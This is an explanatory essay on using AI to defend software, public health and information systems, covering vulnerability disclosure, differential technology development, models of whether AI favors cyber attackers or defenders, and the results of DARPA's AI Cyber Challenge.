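# Using AI to defend the systems that AI puts at risk

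## What is under threat, and what defense with AI means

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help an attacker break in. Knowledge of how a germ works helps a laboratory design a vaccine, but it could also help someone do harm. A system that produces lifelike fake video also supplies the samples engineers use to build detectors. Specialists call such capabilities dual-use. Defense with AI means using them for protection, by repairing software, detecting outbreaks and exposing fakes, preferably before any harm occurs.

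Dual use creates a practical problem for the companies that supply the models, because a hospital's security engineer and a criminal may type the same request. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who blocks all such requests also hampers defenders. OpenAI's action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), starts from the same observation and argues for giving more defenders access to AI. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the models, but the observation is valid regardless.

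### The life of a software flaw

In this invented example, a small open-source library (code that anyone may read and build into their own programs) shrinks photographs for display. Web shops, a phone maker and a hospital scanner manufacturer use it. A volunteer maintainer looks after the project at weekends. In 2019 a contributor adds support for a new picture format but forgets to make the code check one number in each incoming file. Ordinary photographs cause no trouble, but a specially made one lets its sender run commands on the machine that opens it.

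That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is the working code or sequence of steps that uses the vulnerability. Even at this early stage, AI may introduce the flaw by leaving out the check when it writes the code, or catch the flaw when it reviews the code before release.

Nobody notices the flaw for seven years. That is not unusually long. The Hacker News (2026), reporting on OpenAI's Daybreak security program, lists a 23-year-old flaw in the core of the OpenBSD operating system. During those seven years the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that is unknown to those who could fix it or has no fix yet. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses a different definition. It counts a flaw as a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploited it before a public patch existed, so its totals leave out flaws that defenders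 found and fixed before attackers exploited them.

Then, in March 2026, a researcher points an AI model at the library and receives forty suspected flaws. An attacker could run the same search on the same public code, so AI helps both sides about equally at this step. It helps them less equally at the next step, triage, which means checking whether each suspected flaw is real, new and serious. A model can help by writing a test that triggers the flaw, but the maintainer still has to read the reports, and thirty-nine false alarms can use up a month of weekends. An attacker needs only one finding that works and can discard the rest. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announces a program to support maintainers, acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users" and that many maintainers already face more reports with no more time to handle them. The program therefore has security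 engineers review its findings.

The researcher's report about the missing check is correct. Following a practice called coordinated disclosure, she has sent it privately and agreed not to publish anything until a fix is ready or a set period has passed. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), written for volunteers who receive such reports, says that a report is not a breach and calls it "a head start". AI developers now have their own rules for these reports. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), for example, covers flaws that the company's staff and AI tools find in other people's software. Once the details are public, the flaw receives a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone who uses the library can refer to it by the same number.

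Private disclosure depends on the assumption that an outsider who hears only that something is wrong cannot work out what, and AI weakens that assumption. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that he found an exploit with his own agents, knowing only roughly what the flaw was about, and could have used it well before the public patch. This is one expert's account and does not show how often this would work, but the possibility changes what a maintainer can safely say in public while a fix is under way.

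A real case from 2026 shows the strain. Two serious flaws turned up in PHP, the open-source language behind many websites. As Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports, the security firm Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both. If two friendly teams can arrive at the same flaw, an unfriendly one can too, and every extra week of secrecy becomes a larger gamble. OpenAI drew a five-stage plan from the two-month response:

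1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also turn frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) on the fix, to look for ways around it and for related flaws.
2. Selected organizations get early notice, so that a hosting company, for instance, can test a temporary protection.
3. The responders bring in government.
4. Maintainers widen the circle to more distributors and operators.
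5. The patch ships, and the responders keep helping while operators install it.

Maintainers make the final decision on who gets early notice. Under the plan, they should weigh an organization's protective role, the time it needs and its ability to keep a secret. OpenAI leaves open how to balance wide notice against the risk of a leak, which may be the hardest part of the plan, based on Madhavapeddy's evidence.

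In the invented case, the maintainer removes the vulnerability with a patch, a change to the software that here is one line adding the missing check on the number. AI can draft and test it. But in an open-source project the patch is public, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. Publishing the patch therefore puts those who are slow to install it at greater risk. The web shops update overnight, but the phone maker needs six weeks. Hospitals receive the scanner's update eleven months later, because the manufacturer first has to show that the change does not disturb the scanner. The patch gap is the time between a vulnerability becoming known and the fix being installed where it is needed. AI can shorten it by testing updates and finding the machines that still lack them, but it can also help an attacker build an exploit while the gap is open.

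OpenAI's announcement, quoted by The Hacker News, lists seven steps for defenders: discovery, validation, severity review, disclosure, patch development, testing and deployment. An attacker needs only a flaw, an exploit and one machine that nobody has updated. Several of the defender's steps also go only as fast as people and institutions can work, however fast the models become. Bengio and colleagues add that critical sectors are slower to adopt AI tools because the tools lack standard methods of quality assurance, a constraint that attackers don't face.

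The figures for 2026 suggest that the pressure has moved toward the later steps. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July release, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help with patching. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, which press reports took as a sign that hurried patching was breaking things. The disclosure count measures how many vulnerabilities people find and publish, not how many attackers exploit, and part of the rise comes from defenders finding flaws so they can be fixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined both disclosure and exploitation and concluded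 that AI is measurably changing the pace of each.

### Outbreaks and fakes

Public health and public information have no maintainers and no CVE numbers, but a defender there goes through much the same sequence.

| Step | Software flaw | Outbreak | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A researcher or a model spots a suspicious piece of code | A clinic or a sewage sample shows something unusual | A viewer, platform or newsroom doubts a recording |
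| Judge | The maintainer confirms that the flaw is real, new and serious | A laboratory identifies the germ and how it spreads | A checker establishes where the recording came from and whether anyone altered it |
| Answer | A patch | Tests, treatments, vaccines, cleaner air | A correction, a label or removal |
| Reach | Operators install the patch | Protection gets to the people exposed | The correction gets to those who saw the fake |

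The differences are mostly in the lower half of the table. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, while a vaccine needs factories, trials and people willing to take it. Early warning is therefore worth more in public health, because each week gained at the first step leaves another week for the slower ones. An outbreak may also have no attacker behind it, and a surveillance system that catches a natural epidemic is worth its cost even if nobody ever releases a germ on purpose.

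Defending against fakes becomes difficult at the second step, judging the content. Whether a video is synthetic is a factual question, but people often disagree about whether a message manipulates its audience, and a real recording can also mislead. Even when the judgment is right, the response may fail. Bengio and colleagues report that labeling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. Unlike a software patch, which removes the flaw, a correction may leave people who read it still believing the fake.

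### Choosing which technology comes first

The idea of deliberately speeding up protective technology is older than today's AI. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, and that for the most dangerous inventions a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

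Bostrom's essay classed developments that advance offense and defense equally as neutral for security, unless countries "we identify as responsible" make them, in which case their lead over potential enemies counts as an advantage. A model that finds software flaws looks neutral in this sense, because it finds them for whoever runs it. Its protective value then depends on who has it first. The same reasoning supports differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier, or in a stronger form, than everyone else.

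Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies. They proposed looking across a portfolio of technologies for those that reduce the risks of others. Safety technologies do this by modifying the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a power plant. Defensive technologies limit its harm without changing it, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. The approach works only where people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible. The paper's first abstract called the approach a "principle" that could help even late in the spread of a harmful technology. The abstract as revised in 2023 more modestly presents it as one lens among several and not a replacement for wider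 governance.

In his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict and mix good with bad. This weakens the case for accelerating "defensive AI" as a whole, since today's frontier models are about as general as technologies get. It is less of a problem for narrower products that people build with those models, such as a patching system or an outbreak monitor.

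Sandberg also borrows a test for when a technical fix is likely to solve a problem. The fix should act directly on the cause, people should be able to agree on whether it worked, and it should improve on existing tools. A software patch passes easily. Outbreak detection passes in part, because detecting an outbreak doesn't cure anyone. Manipulation detection does worst, because people disagree about what would count as success. By this test, the best early results should come from software.

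Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the idea political in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding to the "effective accelerationists", who want nearly all technology to advance as fast as possible. He shared their enthusiasm but argued that direction matters as well as speed, and proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. He traced the core idea to earlier writing on differential technology development in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and recommended the 2022 paper on it. His list of things to build includes air filtering, early detection of epidemics, secure operating systems and tools that help readers judge a claim. He distinguished cyber defense, where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, from "info-defense", where they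 often cannot.

Buterin disagrees with Bostrom about who should hold the protective technology. Bostrom, in his exception, trusts responsible countries with a lead. Buterin doubts that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side, and distrusts plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He prefers defenses that work without large central actors, and praises a fund that insists its projects be open source. Still, he accepts some restrictions on AI. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that his follow-up essay proposed legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and a global "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent.

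Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to a powerful model for finding software flaws, fits Bostrom's exception far better than Buterin's program. Publishing such a model openly would suit Buterin's wish for dispersed control, but attackers would get it at the same time as defenders. None of the three proposals settles in general whether to restrict or publish such a model, because the answer depends on how quickly attackers and defenders can each put it to use.

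We can try to measure that by asking three questions. Does AI find problems in real systems, with few enough false alarms that people can act on the real problems? Does the repair reach those at risk, including the hospital with the old scanner? Do attackers benefit as much from the same capability, or get it sooner?

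## Whether attack or defense gains more as AI improves

The offense-defense balance compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. The idea comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an invader needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. On land the defender usually has the advantage, and by an old rule of thumb an invader needs three soldiers for each one it faces. In computer security, most scholars lean toward the view that the attacker has the advantage, though the question has been disputed for decades.

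Whether AI favors attack or defense can depend on which results one counts, so a single ratio cannot capture everything people care about. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2025) asks what would happen if AI made every cyber activity much cheaper. Defenders would save the most, because they spend the most now. Attackers could spend their savings on more attacks, which might steal more data but disable fewer critical systems, or disable them for less time.

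Who is ahead now is a separate question from who gains when both sides invest more. The evidence on who is ahead is thin. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier admitted that he could give only a "hand-wavy answer" when asked who was winning, and he welcomed a new framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain for tracking the trends. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn notes that estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million. Bengio and colleagues add, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI or from better detection.

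Whether attackers or defenders gain as AI improves is easier to reason about, because we only need to work out which side gains, not how much. If AI lets both sides search a hundred times as much code as before, which side ends up better off than it was?

### When both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined the common assumption that only the ratio of attack spending to defense spending matters. If that were true, and $3 million of attack just overcame $1 million of defense, then $6 million would just overcome $2 million, and budgets could grow forever without helping either side. They thought this was often false, and gave the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border does little, because an invader can go around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the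 first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

They therefore let the result of an attack depend on how much each side invests, not only on the ratio between the two amounts. One can hold the ratio fixed, say at equal spending, and ask how well the attacker does as both budgets rise. One can also fix a level of success and ask how much the attacker must spend to reach it.

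Their model of software attacks has one attacker and one defender. The attacker is anybody looking for a zero-day in a particular system. The defender is everyone with an interest in fixing that system, taken together. The system contains N flaws. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, so an attacker who puts in A units finds A flaws and a defender who puts in D units finds D of them, up to the limit of N. If the two searches are unrelated, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

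A × (N − D) / N

The first factor is what the attacker finds. The second is the chance that the defender has missed any given one of those finds.

If both sides' efforts grow together from zero, the attacker and defender rarely find the same flaw at first. Nearly everything the attacker finds is then a usable zero-day, and more effort on both sides means more zero-days. But the number of flaws is finite. As the defender comes close to finding them all, more and more of the flaws the attacker finds are ones the defender already knows, so the number of zero-days peaks and then falls to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also found it in a model of ground invasions, where extra troops first help the attacker break through a thin line and later help the defender fill it.

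Four conditions together are enough to produce it. In software terms, a flaw that the defender has dealt with must be worthless to the attacker. The defender must be able, with enough effort, to deal with every flaw. At some lower level of effort, the attacker must be likely to find at least one flaw that the defender has missed. And the attack must achieve something if it works at any one point, and fail otherwise.

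In missile defense, the attacker may keep gaining as both sides add weapons. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting its target. On average, one missile gets through if the attacker fires ten, and ten get through if it fires a hundred. The ship could stop this trend only by filling the air with so many interceptors that no path remains open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

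They treat AI as a form of investment. A tool that doubles the number of flaws found per hour of work has the same effect as doubling the hours, and both sides can use it. Other things being equal, they expected automated discovery to help attackers until it became good enough to help defenders. The long-run effect would "decisively favor defense" if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

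### A pool of 100 flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share p of them. The attacker finds 100p flaws, and the defender misses a fraction 1 − p of those, so the attacker alone knows of 100p(1 − p) flaws. That number rises from 9 when p is 0.1 to 25 when p is 0.5, then falls back to 9 when p is 0.9. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real software.

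So far the example assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the defender fixes only half of them before the attacker can use them, the number of flaws open to the attacker at p = 0.9 rises from 9 to 49.5. That total is the 9 flaws that only the attacker found plus half of the 81 that both sides found.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all its finds in time | If it fixes four in five | If it fixes half |
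|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

In the right-hand column, better discovery tools never start to favor the defender. If the defender fixes in time a share f of the flaws it finds, the attacker can use 100p(1 − fp) flaws, a number that peaks at p = 1/(2f). When f is one half or less, the peak is at or beyond p = 1, where both sides have found every flaw, so better tools keep giving the attacker more flaws to use. Slow patching thus makes software resemble the ship under missile attack. Defenders reach the second half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where further improvement favors defense, only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find before somebody uses them.

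Even with perfect repair, the nine usable flaws left at the good end of the curve are plenty for an attacker who needs one. To get one flaw that the defender has missed, an attacker must find, on average, about 1.1 flaws when the defender has found 10 of the 100, two when the defender has found 50, ten when the defender has found 90, and all 100 when the defender has found 99. The defender's work still helps during the early rise in the attacker's count. If the attacker's share stays at 0.5, a defender who goes from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the usable flaws from 45 to 25. The attacker gains in the early phase only because its own effort is growing too.

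The example assumes that a program has a finite number of flaws and that nobody adds more, which may limit how far it applies to real programs. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that new features and suppliers' changes introduce new flaws, and that even repairs can do so. A defender who has found 90 of 100 flaws and then ships an update with 50 more has found 90 of 150, or 60 percent, and is back near the middle of the table. Lohn thinks AI will almost certainly increase the amount of code that needs protecting, and probably its complexity. The outcome therefore depends on whether defenders search new code faster than developers write it.

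Independent search is a more doubtful assumption, and relaxing it helps the defender. If both sides ran the same model in the same way and found the same 50 flaws, and the defender patched them all in time, the attacker would have none left to exploit, instead of 25. Until then, the overlap would protect nobody. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimized tools might overlap more than human bug-hunters do, though the evidence on humans was mixed. Eric Rescorla had argued in 2005 that attackers seldom rediscover what defenders find, in which case defensive searching achieves little, and a RAND study from 2017 gave his view some support. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), from Harvard's Belfer Center, described academic work on the subject as scarce and assembled more than 2,600 vulnerabilities to estimate the rate. Ozment tested the assumption on eight years of flaws in the OpenBSD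 operating system and found that modelers often relied on independence without checking it. All of this work predates the current tools. The PHP flaw that two security firms found separately in 2026 is consistent with greater overlap, but it is one case.

The example also assumes both sides are equally skilled. Lohn considers a strong defensive agent that finds and closes a million ways in, facing a weak offensive agent that finds only a thousand. If each draws at random from a very large pool, the attacker still wins whenever even one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. But if the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the attacker gets nothing and needs an equally capable model to compete. Developers who give defenders a better model first are counting on the second case being closer to reality. Nobody has yet published data that would settle which case is closer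 for today's frontier models.

### The arguments for each side

Lohn's longer study collected nine arguments from the literature for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, then asked how each would change as AI went from today's level to reliable independent work, expert skill and beyond. He concluded that there is no single answer to which side gains more, and called his judgments on the individual arguments preliminary. Several of the arguments are responses to one another, and the disagreement is mostly about which will hold at greater speed and scale.

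The best-known argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw and can keep trying until something works. An October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the counterargument that getting in is seldom enough. An intruder may have to pass a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, find the valuable data and steal it, and someone may notice any of these steps. If an attack takes five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed, the whole attack succeeds about one time in three.

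That reply is weaker when attackers can easily repeat their attempts. Ten independent attempts at those odds succeed at least once 98 percent of the time. To bring the overall risk back to one in three, the defender would have to push the success rate of each attempt below 4 percent. Lohn makes the same point without the arithmetic, and adds that more attempts give defenders more chances to trace the attacker and shut down its equipment. He seems to have grown more worried since. According to CSET's summary, his December 2025 op-ed, *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*, warns that layered defenses may break down against adaptive attackers working at large scale. Some single flaws also bypass all the layers. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, let outsiders read private data straight from a website's server.

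Defenders do control the network where those steps take place. They can slow down suspicious connections or require a person to approve the deletion of important files, which delays ordinary users a little and an automated intruder a lot. They can also run large models on their own machines. An intruder who wants AI help inside the network must use a small model or send data out, and either may reveal the intrusion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems as of February 2026 also tended to lose track of long operations and fail to recover from simple errors. That helped defenders, but they shouldn't count on these weaknesses lasting.

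Mistakes also hurt attackers less than defenders. If an exploit crashes, the attacker can try again, but a defender's faulty repair can cause the damage it was meant to prevent. Lohn gives the example of the security company CrowdStrike, whose defective update in 2024 grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many sectors. A tool that is right 95 percent of the time may therefore be much more useful to an attacker than to a hospital. AI developers now win attention for novel feats, and Lohn proposes rewarding them instead for reliability on dull tasks, such as adjusting configurations and writing patches. The counterargument is that failure can also hurt attackers by exposing their intentions, methods and infrastructure. If AI becomes good at testing updates before anyone installs them, defenders would also lose much of this disadvantage.

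Slow repair does the most harm in the 100-flaw example. Three specialists writing in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) explain why AI may widen the gap between attack and defense. AI can reduce the number of steps needed to find flaws, build exploits and deceive people, but checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches are harder to compress. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* noted that repairs already trailed far behind discoveries in Project Glasswing's early figures.

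Attackers are already fast, so they have less room to speed up. Many defenders patch far more slowly than the technology requires, so the same improvement in AI could save them months where it saves attackers days. Lohn also wants governments to fund live patching, which changes software while it is running, because having to restart machines is one reason administrators delay patching. None of these gains is automatic, because someone still has to approve the changes, and defenders usually have more layers of approval than criminals do.

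Defenders often have an early advantage in finding flaws because they have a program's source code, its human-readable text, while outsiders have only the finished product. Bengio and colleagues report that AI results from tests with source code do not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker lacks it. This advantage disappears for open-source software, and it may shrink for closed programs as AI gets better at reverse engineering, or working out a program's design from the finished product.

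Defenders' other advantage is that they can check code before release. Murphy and Stone cite a flaw in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed. Google found it with AI, and it was fixed before the faulty version reached the public. In the 100-flaw example, a defender who removes 90 flaws before release leaves 10, of which an equally skilled attacker finds 9. This matches the table's second column, but slow patching can't raise the number to 49.5, because no customer ever had the other 90 flaws.

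But it does nothing for old code already in wide use, and firms under pressure to ship may skip it. If a few AI systems come to write most software, they may also repeat the same mistake across many products. Lohn's more ambitious answer is provable security, where engineers prove mathematically that a component cannot misbehave in specified ways. No attacker, however capable, can find a flaw that the proof has excluded. When he wrote in 2025, only a few small pieces of software and hardware had met that standard.

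Forecasters who accept most of these arguments still disagree about which side will gain first. The National Academies specialists expect attackers to gain in the near term and think defenders could gain later if they move from occasional checks to continuous ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a similar sequence, but their model assumes both sides speed up equally, whereas the specialists think attackers' work is easier to speed up. Caleb Withers, in a report for the think tank CNAS (2025), sees the opposite order. He thinks AI has so far helped defenders respond to new threats at scale, but that future frontier models could tip the balance toward attackers. The two forecasts may partly concern different technologies, since long-established defensive uses of AI, such as filtering, need none of the autonomy that worries Withers. Bengio and colleagues think the outcome depends partly on choices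 about who gets access to models, what research gets funded and what standards apply to deployment.

### Organizations that adopt defenses late

All the reasoning about scaling depends on defenders investing when attackers do, and Murphy and Stone think many will not. They contrast "leading-edge" organizations, such as large technology companies, with "trailing-edge" ones that run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They cite 2025 UK government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year.

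Such neglect may have made a certain sense. A break-in used to need skilled people at many stages, and there were never enough of them to attack every weak target. Criminals went where the expected return exceeded the cost. A company that might yield $5,000 was fairly safe while attacking it cost $10,000 in labor, however bad its defenses were. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same company becomes worth attacking although nothing about it has changed. (The dollar figures are invented, but the logic is Murphy and Stone's.)

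AI also shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and a working exploit. By the time a late adopter reaches the standard of today's best defenders, that standard may no longer be good enough. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to spend more only after suffering substantial damage, as companies tend to do now. Some of the harm will fall on customers whose data the firms have lost, and firms seldom have to compensate them.

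Suppliers can do part of the work for small organizations. A small business that uses a major company's phones or cloud services benefits from that company's security team. Murphy and Stone acknowledge this, but point out that many customers also run homegrown software that no supplier maintains. Lohn raises the possibility that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organizations could defend themselves about as well as the largest ones do today, and might even be harder targets because they have fewer systems to attack. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues the opposite, on the grounds that the largest organizations have the most data for training defensive AI and the most to lose. An analysis in Lawfare similarly predicts that AI will make the least difference where state-backed attackers face wealthy targets. These sources disagree largely about whether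 protection will come as a finished service or as a tool that someone on site must know how to use. The UK figures give little reason to rely on a tool that needs on-site skill, although they describe firms' habits and not their losses.

Products already differ widely in how quickly their flaws are repaired. *Prioritization to Prediction v7*, a study by the security vendor Kenna Security, found that organizations took about 900 days to reach a given level of repair for flaws in Linux and SAP software, but about 22 days for Google and Microsoft products. Repair always outpaced exploitation for the Google and Microsoft products, while defenders were ahead in only 3 of 24 months for Siemens and WordPress. The data predate current AI tools, but they show that an average would be of little use to the owner of any particular system.

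An average can even improve while the weakest organizations get worse. Take ten organizations, each with its own pool of 100 flaws, and assume again that they fix whatever they find. At first, attackers find half of the flaws. Eight of the organizations also find half, which leaves 25 usable flaws in each. The other two find a tenth, which leaves 45. The average is 29. Then AI raises the attackers' share to nine tenths. The eight organizations also reach nine tenths, but the other two still find only a tenth. The eight now have 9 usable flaws each and the two have 81. The average has dropped to 23.4, which would look like progress in a national statistic. But attackers don't choose their targets at random, and as Lohn notes, they can look for the hospital or school with the worst defenses.

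## The DARPA contest for systems that find and fix flaws unaided

An organization without security staff would gain most from a system that finds flaws, proves they are real and repairs them without human help. DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, has run two contests to get such systems built. It calls the entries cyber reasoning systems.

The first such contest was the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016. In its all-day final, seven machines patched custom-made software while looking for weaknesses in their opponents' copies (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million despite crashing more than halfway through, according to *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016). The machines did not repair any software used outside the contest.

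The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source projects and let the entrants' systems use commercial language models. ARPA-H, the government's research agency for health, joined in March 2024. It committed $20 million and wanted the contest to address weaknesses in health care, where attacks had been rising, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied model credits, and Microsoft supplied cloud computing. Forty-two teams entered. After a semifinal in August 2024, seven qualified for $2 million each and a place in the final. DARPA (2024) made both conditional on the teams agreeing to publish their systems as open source afterwards.

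### Planted flaws and points

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the final and draws on the contest's database and all seven finalists' code. Its writers include members of the winning team and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest, so they knew the material well but were not independent of the contest.

The organizers copied 24 real projects, ranging from a 16,000-line image library to Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines. They planted 63 flaws in these copies, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on historical ones but changing them so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. A few were real flaws that nobody had yet reported. In some challenges, the competing systems had to search a whole program. In others, they had to determine whether a proposed change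 to the code introduced a flaw. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw and served only as places to look for real ones.

A system claimed a flaw by submitting a proof, an input that made the program crash or misbehave in a way the organizers could reproduce. A proof earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a judgment of whether another tool's warning was correct up to 1. Systems could earn up to 7 more by linking the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw, but they lost points for a wrong link. The value of proofs and patches fell steadily to half by the deadline, six or twelve hours after the challenge opened. For a flaw with no warning attached, a system that immediately submitted a proof and a patch and linked them correctly earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, while a system that could only find flaws would have earned 2.

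The organizers tested each patch against the proofs of all seven teams as well as their own, so a patch that blocked only one way of triggering the flaw failed. They then multiplied the points for each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. The formula forgives a lot. A team that was wrong half the time lost about 6 percent of its points. One correct report in forty, like the batch that the researcher received for the photograph library, would have cost 90 percent. A volunteer maintainer would probably stop reading long before that, so the teams' accuracy matters more than the size of the penalties suggests.

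### How a finalist's system worked

All seven finalists used fuzzing, a technique much older than language models. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on slightly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code or cause a crash. A small adapter, called a harness, feeds the inputs to one part of the program. Google's OSS-Fuzz service already fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the organizers built their challenges on it.

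Fuzzers work poorly on programs that only process inputs in a strict format, such as PDF. Most teams therefore had language models read the harness and write short scripts that produced well-formed starting inputs. In most systems, models also looked for suspicious code directly and then tried to build an input that would trigger the suspected flaw. An input that failed could still help, because the fuzzer could alter it until it triggered the flaw.

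The system confirmed a flaw mechanically, by running the input and counting a reproducible crash as proof. Because an unproved suspicion earned nothing by itself, the contest kept out many of the false alarms that wear maintainers down.

To repair a flaw, a language model received the crash report and the relevant code, looked for the cause and wrote a change. Each system then rebuilt the program and checked that the proof no longer worked, and six of the seven also ran the project's own tests. If a step failed, the system sent the error back to the model, which tried again. One team, Shellphish, also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to check whether the flaw was gone.

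The teams divided the work between older tools and models very differently, as Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of the scores shows.

| Team | Approach | Proof points, C | Proof points, Java | Patch points | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Several independent fuzzing and model-based searches, eight patch-writing agents | 52.6 | 27.0 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed workflow, with mid-range models where older tools fell short | 31.0 | 21.3 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
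| Theori | Model agents in charge of nearly every stage | 22.7 | 31.6 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 23 model strategies on top of basic fuzzing | 22.6 | 29.7 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 53 components covering the widest range of techniques | 31.4 | 16.5 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Search mainly by fuzzing, with models in a supporting role | 49.1 | 21.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
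| Lacrosse | Search by fuzzing, with several models for patching | 1.5 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

The two teams that scored highest for proofs in C had invested heavily in fuzzing, while the top two in Java had relied most on language models. Zhang and colleagues checked this pattern in the laboratory by running an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs more often have to be meaningful to the program. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. The researchers give language models most of the credit, partly because the Fuzzing Brain team found several of these flaws after adding little besides language models to basic fuzzing.

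### The results of the final

The seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (August 2025) reports that together they found 54 planted flaws, patched 43, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. No single system did as well as the group. The winning team's report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), credits the team's own system with finding 43 flaws and 42-b3yond-6ug's with finding 41.

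In the slides for the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the program manager Andrew Carney reported that the systems found 77 percent and patched 61 percent of 70 planted flaws. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the percentages to 86 and 68. The corrected announcement still calls the 63 flaws "challenges", although there were 53 challenges, and it describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found, when it is a share of all those planted. The systems patched 80 percent of the 54 flaws they found.

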